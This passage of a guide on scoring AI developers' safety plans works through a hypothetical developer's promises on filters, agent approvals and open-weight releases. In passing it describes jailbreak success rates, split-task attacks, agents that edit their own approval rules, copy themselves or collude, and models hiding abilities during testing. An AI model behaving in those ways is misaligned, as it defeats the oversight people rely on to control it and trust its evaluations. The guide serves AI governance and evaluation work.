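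Suppose Tarn will accept a 0.1% chance each year of a certain disaster, and its large model would create a 2% chance without safeguards. The safeguards then have to remove 95% of the risk. If Tarn's next model would create a 10% chance, they have to remove 99%. If downloaders can strip every safeguard from the smaller model, Tarn can stay within its tolerance only by posting a model that creates no more than a 0.1% chance without safeguards. Tarn can therefore meet the same tolerance by improving the safeguards on its assistant, but it has to limit what the downloadable model can do.

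These numbers are invented, and Campos and colleagues acknowledge that linking a model's abilities to real risk is still difficult. In its specimen plan, METR gives a similar warning about scores on public tests of hacking and biology. But even without reliable numbers, an assessor can check whether a plan sets both a capability threshold and a standard for how well the safeguards must work. A developer that sets only the threshold has promised much less than it seems to.

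For agents, the most specific source appears to be the Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published in February 2026. It extends the AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide from the American standards agency NIST to governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) reports that the researchers consider traditional model-centred methods inadequate for agents. Their list of risks includes agents that undermine oversight, copy themselves, collude, or pass false information to one another.

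Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) accepts that these risks are real but argues that the profile's controls are designed as if the risks were absent, because the profile still relies on a design meant for single models. This criticism suggests checking, for any criterion for agents, whether the safeguard would still work if the agent were trying to get round it. For example, a rule that every payment needs approval gives little protection if the agent can edit the rule.

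Ziosi and colleagues compared five developers' plans with international standards on risk management and suggested two improvements that apply to every module. Developers should consider how people will use a model when they assess its risks, and should explain which safeguards apply at each level of risk and why. The standards can be abstract, and they weren't written with frontier AI in mind.

### How other industries match rigour to risk

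Engineers in other fields have long had to decide how much evidence to demand for different degrees of danger. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. Each applies to a safety function, a single job such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. The table gives the failure rates for functions that operate only occasionally.

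| Level | Chance that the function fails when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | Between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 |
| 2 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 |

Engineers choose the level by comparing the danger without the function to the danger they can accept. If the tank would burst once every 10 years without the valve, and the company can accept a burst once every 5,000 years, the valve may fail no more than once in 500 emergencies, which puts it in level 2. A chemical plant can have functions at several levels, just as Tarn can have systems in several classes.

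Higher levels also require more thorough design and testing, and more independent checks. At level 1, it may be enough for someone outside the design work to assess the function, whereas level 4 requires a separate organisation.

Aviation has even lower failure rates. As Campos and colleagues explain, the American regulator allows failures that would prevent a safe landing less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. The regulator set that limit, whereas the Code and SB 53 let AI developers define their own thresholds.

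An integrity level for Tarn's request filter would mean something quite different from one for a valve. Engineers can measure how often valves fail by studying thousands of similar ones, and usually nobody is trying to make them fail. An attacker who fails to get past a filter can try again. Suppose the filter misses one dangerous request in 1,000, which would place it in level 2. Someone who made 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once, even if each attempt were independent. In practice, attackers learn from their failures, and one who finds a wording that works can share it with thousands of others.

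More testing wouldn't solve this problem. If a filter blocked all 30,000 randomly chosen test requests, Tarn could be 95% confident that the filter would miss fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests of the same kind. But a new jailbreak may be nothing like the requests in the test.

IEC 61508 makes a similar distinction. Its failure rates mainly concern random hardware failures. A software mistake occurs every time the same conditions arise, so for software the standard prescribes development and testing methods that get stricter at higher levels. An AI benchmark can likewise require better evidence and more independent checks for more dangerous systems, without claiming to know their failure rates.

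### Three criteria written out

The criteria below use five scores. To get a score, a plan must meet every requirement for that score and for the lower ones. The benchmark sets a required score for each criterion. For example, an assessor might require 50 for a system whose model is well below the capability thresholds and 75 for one whose model has reached them. People disagree about how high the required scores should be.

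The hosted assistant's criterion concerns attackers who want dangerous help.

| Score | What the developer promises |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing about dangerous requests, or only that it takes misuse seriously |
| 25 | Filters or refusals, without saying which dangers they cover or when they will be ready |
| 50 | Filters for named dangers, ready before it releases a model that reaches the matching capability threshold |
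| 75 | A maximum success rate for attackers, which skilled testers check before release, partly by splitting dangerous tasks into harmless-looking requests |
| 100 | Outside confirmation of that rate, regular measurement after release, and a deadline for restricting access if attackers exceed it |

The maximum success rate in the fourth row is the kind of control indicator that Campos and colleagues recommend. The split-task test comes from METR, which warns in its sample plan that attackers may divide a task into innocent-looking questions and put them to several models.

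Suppose Tarn's plan contains this passage:

> Before we release a model that reaches our High threshold for biology, we will filter requests and answers for help with biological weapons. Outside experts will try to defeat the filter, and we will fix the weaknesses they find.

This gets 50. Tarn names the danger, says when the filter will be ready and sensibly brings in outside experts, but it doesn't say how well the filter has to perform. The experts could defeat it in every session, and Tarn could still release the model after blocking only the wordings they used. Tarn would get 75 if it promised not to release the model until skilled testers, including some who split up their requests, succeeded in fewer than one attempt in 100.

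The agent's criterion concerns what it can do without a person's approval.

| Score | What the developer promises |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing about what the agent may do |
| 25 | Some control for the user, such as a stop button or approval of "sensitive" actions, without saying which actions |
| 50 | A list of actions that need approval by default, including payments, deletions and messages to other people |
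| 75 | Access only to the tools and data that a task needs, limits that the agent can't change, and new tests before it gets a new tool |
| 100 | A maximum rate of harmful actions in outside tests with hidden instructions, monitoring of agents that work together, and withdrawal of tools if agents exceed the rate |

Tarn's plan has this to say:

> Our agent asks for confirmation before sensitive actions where appropriate, and users can stop it at any time. We will retest the agent whenever we add a tool.

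This gets only 25 because a reader can't tell whether a payment counts as sensitive, or who decides when asking is appropriate. The promise to repeat the tests is valuable, and METR includes a similar one in its specimen plan, but it doesn't raise the score because Tarn hasn't met the requirement for 50. If it did, a developer could collect points for easy promises while leaving the agent free to spend the user's money. The assessor should mention the promise in the written comments, so that Tarn knows that adding a list of actions would bring it to 50.

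The downloadable model's criterion concerns tests on altered copies.

| Score | What the developer promises |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing specific to models it posts, or only safeguards that a downloader can remove |
| 25 | An assessment before release, but only of the model as it ships |
| 50 | Tests on a copy after removing its refusals, training it further in dangerous subjects and attaching common tools |
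| 75 | A limit, fixed in advance and with a margin for error, above which it won't post the weights |
| 100 | Outside testers who repeat the work, and a trial period on the developer's own servers before it posts the weights |

The European Commission's Code gives some support to both requirements in the last row. It generally requires developers to give independent evaluators access to the version of a model with the fewest safeguards, and it lists keeping the weights private at first as an example of a safeguard.

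Tarn's passage is more careful this time:

> Before we post a model's weights, our engineers will take a copy, train away its refusals, train it further in biology and hacking, and connect it to common agent tools. If the copy reaches our High threshold in either subject, or comes within the margin of error of it, we will not post the weights.

This gets 75. Tarn tests the model in the form an attacker would use and has decided in advance what result would stop the release. But Tarn's own engineers do all the testing, and they may not try as hard as a determined attacker. The promise also depends on where Tarn has set its High threshold, which needs its own criterion.

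### Risk budgets and mandated safeguards

These criteria contain two kinds of requirement. A maximum success rate for attackers sets a result that the developer can achieve however it chooses, while a list of actions that need approval specifies what the developer must do. Caputo and colleagues describe a choice between two systems of regulation that differ in the same way.

With a risk budget, the developer estimates how much risk a system creates and how much each safeguard would remove. It can choose any combination of safeguards that brings the risk down to an acceptable level, and an outside auditor can check the result. The memo describes a hypothetical refusal technique that makes it 10% harder to get dangerous help from a model and costs $500,000. A developer that found a cheaper way to reduce risk by the same amount could use it instead, so companies would have a reason to invent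 better safeguards.

With mandated safeguards, a regulator decides which safeguards systems at each level of risk must have, whatever they cost. This is less flexible, but Caputo and colleagues think it might work better while the science is immature, or if regulators don't trust companies to balance cost against safety. They suggest that some safeguards, such as protection against theft of the weights, may be worth requiring in any case.

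Suppose Tarn finds that most users approve everything its agent proposes without reading it. Under a risk budget, Tarn could replace most of the approval requests with a spending limit and a list of trusted recipients, if it could show that these prevented at least as much harm. Under a mandate, it would have to keep asking. But unlike a mandate, a risk budget would give Tarn a reason to produce an optimistic estimate if it simply wanted to remove an annoying feature.

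An outside assessor can check less than a regulator or auditor can. Anyone can read a plan and see whether it requires approval for payments, but checking a claim that the agent causes harm in fewer than one task in a million requires data that only Tarn has. Most criteria in a benchmark for published plans should therefore name the safeguards they expect.

The European Commission's Code shows how to keep the benchmark from becoming too rigid. It lists specific security measures but accepts alternatives that achieve the same objective, if the developer justifies them in its report on the model. An assessor can treat safeguards in the modules the same way. If Tarn published good evidence that spending limits worked better than approval requests, it would get the points for approval requests, but it would get none for merely stating that it uses "equivalent measures".

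This exception has limited use for downloadable models. Caputo and colleagues argue that an extremely capable system may be too dangerous to deploy, whatever safeguards the developer adds, if attackers can remove or bypass them. Adding a better filter or a stricter licence doesn't exempt a developer from the limit in Tarn's third passage.

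## Choosing a standard when experts and developers disagree

Tarn promised not to publish its smaller model's weights if its engineers could modify a copy to reach or nearly reach Tarn's High threshold. That promise scored 75 out of 100, and the assessor must decide whether 75 is enough. Informed people disagree widely about how strong such a promise should be.

### Four yardsticks

An assessor could judge a safety plan by what the law requires, what the best developers already do, what regulators demand of a nuclear plant or an airliner, or what would actually keep the system safe. Each standard leads to a different verdict on Tarn's promise.

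| Yardstick | Verdict on Tarn's promise | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Legal minimum | Passes | Tarn describes its thresholds and how it tests for them, as SB 53 requires |
| Best current practice | Among the best | Few developers test altered copies thoroughly before release |
| Nuclear power and aviation | Fails | Tarn gives no likelihood of disaster, chose its own limit and checks its own work |
| Actual safety | Unknown | The High threshold may be too high, and the tests may miss something |

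The legal minimum is the easiest standard to defend, because legislators chose it and the state can enforce it. It suits a reader who wants to know whether Tarn is breaking the law. But Tarn could meet it even with a High threshold that no model will reach for years.

Best current practice is possible, since someone is already doing it. By that standard, Tarn does very well, given how few open-weight models met Paskov and colleagues' criteria for testing.

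A standard based on other developers' plans falls when those plans get weaker. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached danger thresholds. A plan with no promise to pause therefore compares better with leading developers' plans than it did two years ago, even though those developers' models have become much more capable.

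Older industries offer a standard that doesn't depend on AI developers. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, write that the American nuclear regulator requires operators to show that the risk of core damage is below one in 10,000 per reactor each year, and the risk of a large radioactive release below one in a million. Across a hundred reactors, those limits would allow about one damaged core a century and one large release every 10,000 years. Nuclear engineers can estimate such rates because they understand how reactors fail, but an AI developer that had to produce a similar figure today would mostly be guessing.

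Most people would choose actual safety as the standard if anyone could measure it. Outsiders can't check whether Tarn's threshold is below the point where a model becomes dangerous, and Tarn can't be sure that its engineers will find everything a determined downloader could.

### The charge of unreasonable confidence

Collman, Rogero and Brewer think developers' plans fall far short of this last standard. Their paper, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, reviews five plans published between December 2023 and March 2025. It appeared in a series from MIRI, a research institute known for its pessimism about advanced AI, but the views are their own.

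Their argument starts from the developers' own warnings that AI could cause catastrophes as bad as human extinction. A developer lists the routes to catastrophe it can think of, tests for warning signs on each one, and carries on if it finds none. This makes sense only if the dangers missing from the list and those the tests missed are, taken together, acceptably small. None of the five developers estimates how large those dangers are or describes a process for estimating them, so they have not justified their confidence in carrying on.

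Collman and colleagues find signs of this confidence in small choices of wording. Google DeepMind described its safeguards for models that "pose" risks of severe harm. But it could only know which models it had assessed as posing them, since a capable model might hide an ability during testing. Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it didn't yet understand the danger well enough. Yet it also promised a compelling case that it had overlooked no threat carrying substantial risk.

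The experts want developers to estimate the total risk, including unknown dangers, and to commit to stopping when that risk exceeds the expected benefits. The estimate can be a guess, as long as the developer updates it. They point out that NASA frequently publishes both its estimated chance of catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would halt.

A developer's estimate of total risk can be useful even if it is a guess. Collman and colleagues expect critics to attack any figure that a developer publishes, and they say this is largely the purpose, because nobody can challenge an estimate that a company keeps to itself. But published guesses would be a bad way to rank developers, since the most candid company could easily look the most dangerous. An assessor should give credit for a reasoned estimate without giving more credit for a lower one.

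The argument also doesn't establish Collman and colleagues' view that disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence with today's understanding. It shows that developers haven't justified their confidence, but a risk can be low even if nobody has shown that it is.

Some of the plans have changed since the review. Anthropic now promises an overall assessment of risk in a report every three to six months, which partly meets the standard. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) still states its main claims in words rather than numbers, such as that a certain kind of hidden misalignment is "very unlikely".

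The criticism matters most where a developer can't correct a mistake, as with weights Tarn has already posted. The standard for downloadable models should therefore include a wider margin for what tests may have missed than the standard for hosted assistants.

### Numbers or words

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers want developers to replace qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk. *Scaling AI Safely*, the Federation of American Scientists' early critique of Anthropic's and OpenAI's first plans, says reasonable people will differ over phrases like "meaningfully improved assistance". Safeguards cost money, so a developer has a reason to choose the reading that requires fewer of them. Ziosi and colleagues add that developers should connect each threshold to the likelihood and severity of harm. Otherwise nobody can tell whether "High" in biology is as dangerous as "High"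 in cybersecurity.

Developers answer that the science can't support such precision. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology when it released version 3.0 of its policy. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

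The Federation of American Scientists favours numbers, but it also warns that developers might tick boxes that quickly go out of date instead of judging whether a model is dangerous.

Numerical thresholds can also be ambiguous. In version 3.0, Anthropic set a threshold for AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic (2026) reports that readers could take this to mean doubling the overall rate of progress or only doubling researchers' productivity. The company clarified in April that it meant overall progress. By July it had rewritten the threshold, and a model could now also reach it by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

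British nuclear regulation shows that a mostly qualitative standard can still be strict. Behrens and Özcan explain that British operators must argue, in a document called a safety case, that any further reduction in risk would cost far more than it was worth. The regulator judges each plant separately.

A safety case works because somebody independent reads the argument and can reject it. Anthropic now bases its recommendations on "a strong argument" that the risk is contained, which sounds like a safety case. But its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally decide whether the argument is good enough.

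An assessor can demand numbers for whatever a developer can measure directly, such as how often testers get past a filter or how often an agent obeys hidden instructions. For dangers that nobody can measure yet, such as sabotage by an internal system, a written argument should score highly only if the developer gives an outsider the authority to reject it.

### Firm promises or discretion

A developer that makes a firm promise commits itself before it has a commercial reason to do something else, but discretion would let it act on what it learns. Outsiders often can't tell whether a change reflects learning or backsliding.

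Anthropic's first policy required thorough tests every three months. The company once finished three days late and said the delay let its staff improve the tests. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had pushed teams to test often instead of well. This explanation is plausible, but a company that found the tests a nuisance would also give it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) was a much bigger change. Anthropic had previously called its policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Under the new version, it will maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its competitors do. Stronger measures, such as security that could stop a state from stealing the weights, became recommendations for the whole industry,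 and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone.

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem, in which each developer's restraint achieves little unless the others join in. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

Anthropic also gave practical reasons when it announced the change. Governments had acted slowly, and ambiguous test results made a weak case for asking other companies to act. Some measures it might need looked impossible for one company, since RAND describes its highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic says that it could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

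Like Anthropic's plan, version 2 of OpenAI's plan, from 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm that the risks have changed before it makes an adjustment, and to announce the adjustment publicly.

In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund describe how their view of the change went from rather negative to more positive. A footnote in the old commitment already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. If Anthropic had kept that commitment and then relied on the footnote, it would have been tempted to argue that it was adding very little risk, even when it wasn't. Williams and Freund prefer a company to be honest about what it will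 do.

They still see drawbacks in Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause. Anthropic had let people believe the promise was binding, and some of them no longer trust its commitments. Breaking an explicit promise would also have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators. A report in which Anthropic admits to a high risk and deploys the model anyway won't have the same effect. Other companies might copy the retreat without copying the new reports.

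The blogger thezvi says in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments in favour of arguments that it judges reasonable itself.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate its research. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with one can show the risk is contained. It concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether either situation applies. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes the leading American companies as often only a few months apart, so the first promise, which applies when Anthropic is in the lead, may rarely come into force.

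A developer can be careful without having promised to be. Mathur reports that in November 2026 Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that when a critic complained that version 3 had abandoned unilateral commitments, Amodei listed other sacrifices, including strict biology filters and the delayed release of Mythos. These choices are good evidence about Anthropic's character. But a plan has to protect the public even when the people in charge are under pressure or have been replaced, and nobody could have held the company to a delay it had never promised.

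The fairest way to score a conditional promise is by what the developer must do if the condition fails. Anthropic would get full credit for the protections it maintains regardless of what competitors do, and very little for its promise to delay if it has a clear lead.

Public goals with deadlines also deserve some credit. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of being able, by January 2027, to find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it met the goal in October. Anthropic judged its own success, but outsiders at least know what it was trying to do and by when.

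### Total risk or added risk

Developers who worry about competitors tend to ask how much risk they add to what others have already released. If Tarn holds back a downloadable model that is no more capable than ten others on the internet, attackers will use one of the others and researchers will lose a useful tool. But if an epidemic kills people, the harm to them is just as great when several companies share the blame.

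Much of this dispute depends on whether systems substitute for one another. An attacker needs only one good model, so a rival's model that anyone can download makes Tarn's less important. Accident risks, however, add up across developers, so no developer can excuse its own agents by pointing to another's. If ten developers each run internal agents with a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 1%.

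The argument that a model adds little to existing risk is therefore a reasonable defence for a downloadable model whose main danger is misuse, but a poor one for agents and internal systems that might do damage by themselves. Hosted assistants fall in between, because the defence relies on rivals' weak filters, which the rivals could fix.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to acknowledging when it thinks its models pose significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. The company must also explain what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards.

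An assessor could expect something similar from every developer. Tarn should state both the total and the added risk, and name the models it compares its own with. A plan that gives only the added risk shouldn't get full marks in any class.

### Benefits, and who sets the limit

Anthropic also promises to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. There is good precedent for this. Behrens and Özcan studied nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and found that government agencies commonly weigh a technology's benefits against its dangers when deciding how much risk to accept. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects AI to bring great benefits in medicine, science and reducing poverty, and argues that the size of the risks depends on how people build it.

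The case against letting developers weigh benefits against risks is that they profit from the decision. A company can always describe a future benefit, such as a cure for cancer, large enough to outweigh almost any risk. The people who benefit may also be different from the people in danger. A firm that lets Tarn's agent make payments gets the convenience and bears most of the risk, so it can decide for itself, but the people who could be harmed by misuse of a downloadable model never got to choose.

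A system's benefits should affect how much risk is acceptable, but they shouldn't raise the score for a safeguard. Similarly, a doctor may prescribe a drug when its benefits outweigh its side effects, but the manufacturer still has to list those side effects.

The remaining question is who decides how much risk is acceptable. The Federation of American Scientists argued that developers would have to state their own tolerances in numbers first, because no scientific method existed for measuring catastrophic risk from AI. It added that a developer's tolerance might differ from a regulator's. In the industries that Behrens and Özcan studied, the government sets the limit and companies have to prove that they meet it.

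Anthropic itself thinks third parties should eventually decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. Mathur reports that Amodei wants regulators to have the power to block commercial releases and internal training.

Mistral has a different objection to the present arrangement. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the company sees a risk in letting a handful of firms decide privately what is safe for everyone. It regards open models that anyone can examine as a check on that power, and says its customers can add the controls they need. Mistral is right to worry about private decisions with public consequences, but releasing a model's weights is also such a decision, and nobody can reverse it.

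An assessor has no more authority than Tarn to decide how much danger the public should accept. The best option for now is for the assessor to require a developer to state its tolerance, mark the developer down if it doesn't, and show whether the plan would also meet a stricter tolerance. If a regulator sets a limit, the assessor should use that instead.

### What formal standards have settled

Standards bodies have so far said much more about procedure than about how much risk is acceptable, although they would seem to be the obvious choice to settle disagreements between experts and developers.

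The international standards ISO 31000, on managing risk, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI, cover how an organisation should identify, analyse and respond to risks, but the organisation chooses its own criteria for judging them. Under NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, organisations should likewise determine their own risk tolerance. An assessor can use these documents to criticise a plan that states no tolerance or gives no reasons for its thresholds, but not to show that a threshold is too high.

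ISO standards also change slowly. Ziosi and colleagues note that ISO reviews them every five years. Anthropic, by comparison, published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

The European technical standards for the AI Act's high-risk duties are for products like recruitment software, so an assessor can't use them to decide how much help with biological weapons is too much. They are also late. In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them by April 2025. The two bodies missed that deadline, and in October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures to speed up the most delayed drafts. The EU has since postponed the duties themselves.

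For the most capable general-purpose models, developers can rely on the EU Code until there are suitable standards. The Code requires a "state-of-the-art" safety plan, which it defines as one at the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. Best practice is what developers of such models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk. A company that signs the Code therefore can't defend a weak provision merely by showing that its competitors have the same one.

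This puts the Code's standard above the peer yardstick, though nobody has said how far. A sensible reading is that Tarn should match the best provision in any developer's plan, and go further where researchers have published something better. For example, if researchers developed a more reliable test for altered copies of a model, Tarn would need to adopt it or explain why not, even if no other developer used it.

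### Working out why assessors disagree

Investors have dealt for years with conflicting ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance records. The same company can do well with one rating firm and badly with another. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six of these firms and found that the correlations between their ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

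The researchers sorted all the raters' indicators into one set of categories to separate three causes of disagreement. Raters differ in scope when they include different subjects, as when one counts lobbying and another ignores it. They differ in measurement when they judge the same subject in different ways, such as by scoring a company's treatment of workers on staff turnover or on the number of lawsuits. They differ in weight when the same subject contributes more to one rater's total than to another's.

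Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. The researchers also found that a rater's overall opinion of a company seemed to influence the scores it gave in individual categories.

All three causes could affect scores for Tarn's agent. One assessor might include protection of the model's weights while another leaves it out. Both might score approval of payments, but one by reading the plan and the other by trying the product. Or they might agree on every criterion and differ only on how much approval should count.

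AI assessments may not follow the same pattern, since they are far fewer and cover a much narrower subject. But the study is a good reason not to spend most of a meeting arguing about weights. Two assessors who want to agree should first score the same sentence from Tarn's plan separately and compare their reasons.

Scoring safety plans adds a cause of disagreement that doesn't arise when a rater only ranks companies. Two assessors can both give Tarn's promise a 75 and still disagree about whether 75 is enough. Better scoring guides won't settle this, because the assessors disagree about how much risk to accept.

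### Working rules

The assessor should score each class of system against two standards and report both scores. The first is best current practice, which shows what Tarn could do now. The second is based on risk, drawing on older industries and the best available evidence, and shows how much more Tarn may need to do. Tarn's downloadable model would do very well on the first and fail the second, and an average would hide both results.

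To keep a standard based on developers' plans from falling, the assessor should keep using the best provision that any developer has published, even after the developer withdraws it, unless the provision has proved unworkable. A developer's word shouldn't be enough to establish that, particularly if the provision was expensive.

For every benchmark, the assessor should list the disputed choices: whether to require numbers, how to treat conditional promises and benefits, which models to use for comparison, and what risk tolerance to assume. The assessor should also say whether changing each choice would change the verdict. A reader who thinks plans should be judged on added risk can then see, without rescoring the plan, that Tarn's downloadable model would do better.

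When the dispute is about facts, the assessor can run a Delphi study, in which experts answer alone, discuss the anonymous answers and then answer again. The assessor publishes the median answer and the range. The assessor could ask, for example, how many of 100 skilled attackers would get past the filter on Tarn's assistant within a week. The assessor shouldn't ask the experts how many successful attacks the public should tolerate, because expertise in AI doesn't give them the right to decide that for everyone else.

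The panel needs people who start from different views. Axios noted that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers include several prominent researchers who share significant concerns about advanced AI. They may well be right, but a developer can dismiss their verdict more easily than one that sceptics helped to reach. If the experts still disagree after discussion, the assessor should use the cautious end of the range for downloadable models and can use the middle for hosted assistants.

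Every benchmark should carry its date and the date of its next review. A review every six months is reasonable at the present pace, or sooner if the law changes or a model passes a major capability threshold. When a developer revises its plan, the assessor should score the new text against both the old benchmark and the current one. If Tarn's score falls on both, Tarn has weakened its plan, but if it falls only on the current one, the assessor has raised the standard.

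## Scoring a plan and combining the scores, with a worked example

With a benchmark for each class and a standard to judge by, the assessor can score the plan. Scoring is mostly careful reading, but the result also depends on which file the assessor reads, how a second reader understands the word "may", and how the assessor combines the scores.

### From document to scores

The assessor starts by saving a copy of the plan with its version number and the date. The version number isn't enough because, as Zhu found, developers sometimes replace a file without changing the number. The assessor also lists any other document that will count, such as a security standard that the developer promises to follow. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar procedure for scoring countries' AI policies, and points out that making the list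 first stops an evaluator from adding a favourable document after seeing a weak result.

Next, the assessor checks whether the plan covers the class. The answer is usually in the plan's definitions. If a plan applies only to "models we deploy externally", it leaves out systems that only the developer's staff use. A plan can cover agents without using the word "agent", for example by promising to test every system with the tools its users will have. If the plan leaves a class out, the assessor gives it 0 on every criterion in that class's module and writes "not covered" beside the score, so that readers can tell an omission from a weak promise.

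Two readers then copy out every passage that bears on each criterion. A keyword search will find most of them, but what the developer is promising, and to whom, depends on the surrounding text. "We will require approval for all payments" commits the developer to much less if it appears under a heading about a trial with business customers.

Each reader scores the plan alone and records the passage and a short reason for each score. Before discussing the scores, the readers calculate how often they agreed. Prabhakar and colleagues recommend keeping these initial scores alongside the agreed ones, because they show how reliable the scoring was and which criteria need rewriting. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), readers who couldn't settle an ambiguous case used the lower score. This rule is sensible for safety plans too, since a developer can remove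 most ambiguities by rewriting a sentence.

Before publishing, the assessor should send the scores to the developer. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which scores developers on how much they disclose, gave companies two weeks to object. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the researchers spent several weeks emailing companies and meeting them by video, and the companies disclosed new information as a result. This process suits an index meant to encourage disclosure. An assessor of safety plans should correct a score if the developer points to a passage that the readers missed, but shouldn't count a promise made by email until the developer adds it to the published plan.

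The assessor then publishes the scores with the passages and reasons.

### "May", silence and cross-references

Stelling and colleagues found that most developers use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for decisions as important as pausing development, often without making clear who has the final say. Developers also tend to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them. Two readers will score such wording differently unless they agree on rules beforehand. The table gives one workable set of rules.

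| Wording | Treatment |
|---|---|
| "We will test the agent before every release" | Full credit for what it promises |
| "We test the agent before every release" | The same, if the developer says elsewhere that it will follow the plan |
| "We will test the agent where appropriate" | Full credit only if the plan says who decides and on what grounds |
| "We will develop tests for the agent" | Credit for research, none for testing |
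| "We may test the agent" | No more than 25 |

The readers still have to consider how a word like "may" affects the promise. "We may restrict access further" does not weaken a firm promise to restrict access, but "we may make exceptions" could cancel nearly all of it.

A plan that contains nothing on a criterion normally scores 0 on it. But sometimes the relevant text exists and the assessor can't read it, perhaps because the developer gave it only to a regulator. Prabhakar and colleagues would mark such a criterion "not scorable", leave it out of the average, and report what share of the criteria they could score.

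A criterion can also not apply to the system. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on their promises to the American government. One promise was to mark AI-generated sound and images so people could recognise them. Fourteen companies got full marks, many of them because they made no models that produced sound or images. The average score for this promise was 92.2% across all 16 companies, but 83.9% across the eight that made such models.

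Scoring by class makes this mistake easy to avoid. A criterion that can't matter for a class gets no weight in that class's benchmark, so it doesn't affect a developer's score. The assessor has to decide this when writing the benchmark, before anyone knows which companies would benefit.

Developers also cite other documents in their plans. If Tarn writes that its agent "complies with our Tool Use Standard", the readers can count that standard if it is public and Tarn promises to follow it. They should save a copy, because Tarn could weaken the standard later without changing the plan. If the standard is secret, the criterion isn't scorable. If Tarn mentions a blog post about how it tests agents, the post earns nothing, because Tarn hasn't promised to keep doing what it describes.

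### How often readers agree

For the 2023 transparency index, two researchers independently gave 1,000 yes-or-no scores and agreed on 85.2% of them. Cohen's kappa, a common measure that corrects for chance agreement, is 0 when two researchers agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The researchers' kappa was 0.67, which implies that they would have agreed about 55% of the time by chance. For the following year's index, researchers agreed on 85.3% of 1,400 scores.

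Wang and colleagues also used yes-or-no scores, but their two readers agreed on only 75.6% of the 480. They blame much of the disagreement on vague promises, such as one to "protect children". It is hard to say what would count as keeping that promise, and safety plans contain plenty of similarly vague language.

Readers are less likely to give exactly the same score when the scale has more steps. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, two assessors scored 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score 60% of the time and were within one step of each other 96.7% of the time. They disagreed most when a document described a safeguard but nothing showed that anyone enforced it. On the five-score scale used for Tarn's plan, even a one-step disagreement is a difference of 25 points.

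Nobody appears to have published comparable figures for safety plans. SaferAI's second readers reviewed existing scores instead of giving their own, and the Future of Life Institute doesn't publish individual grades.

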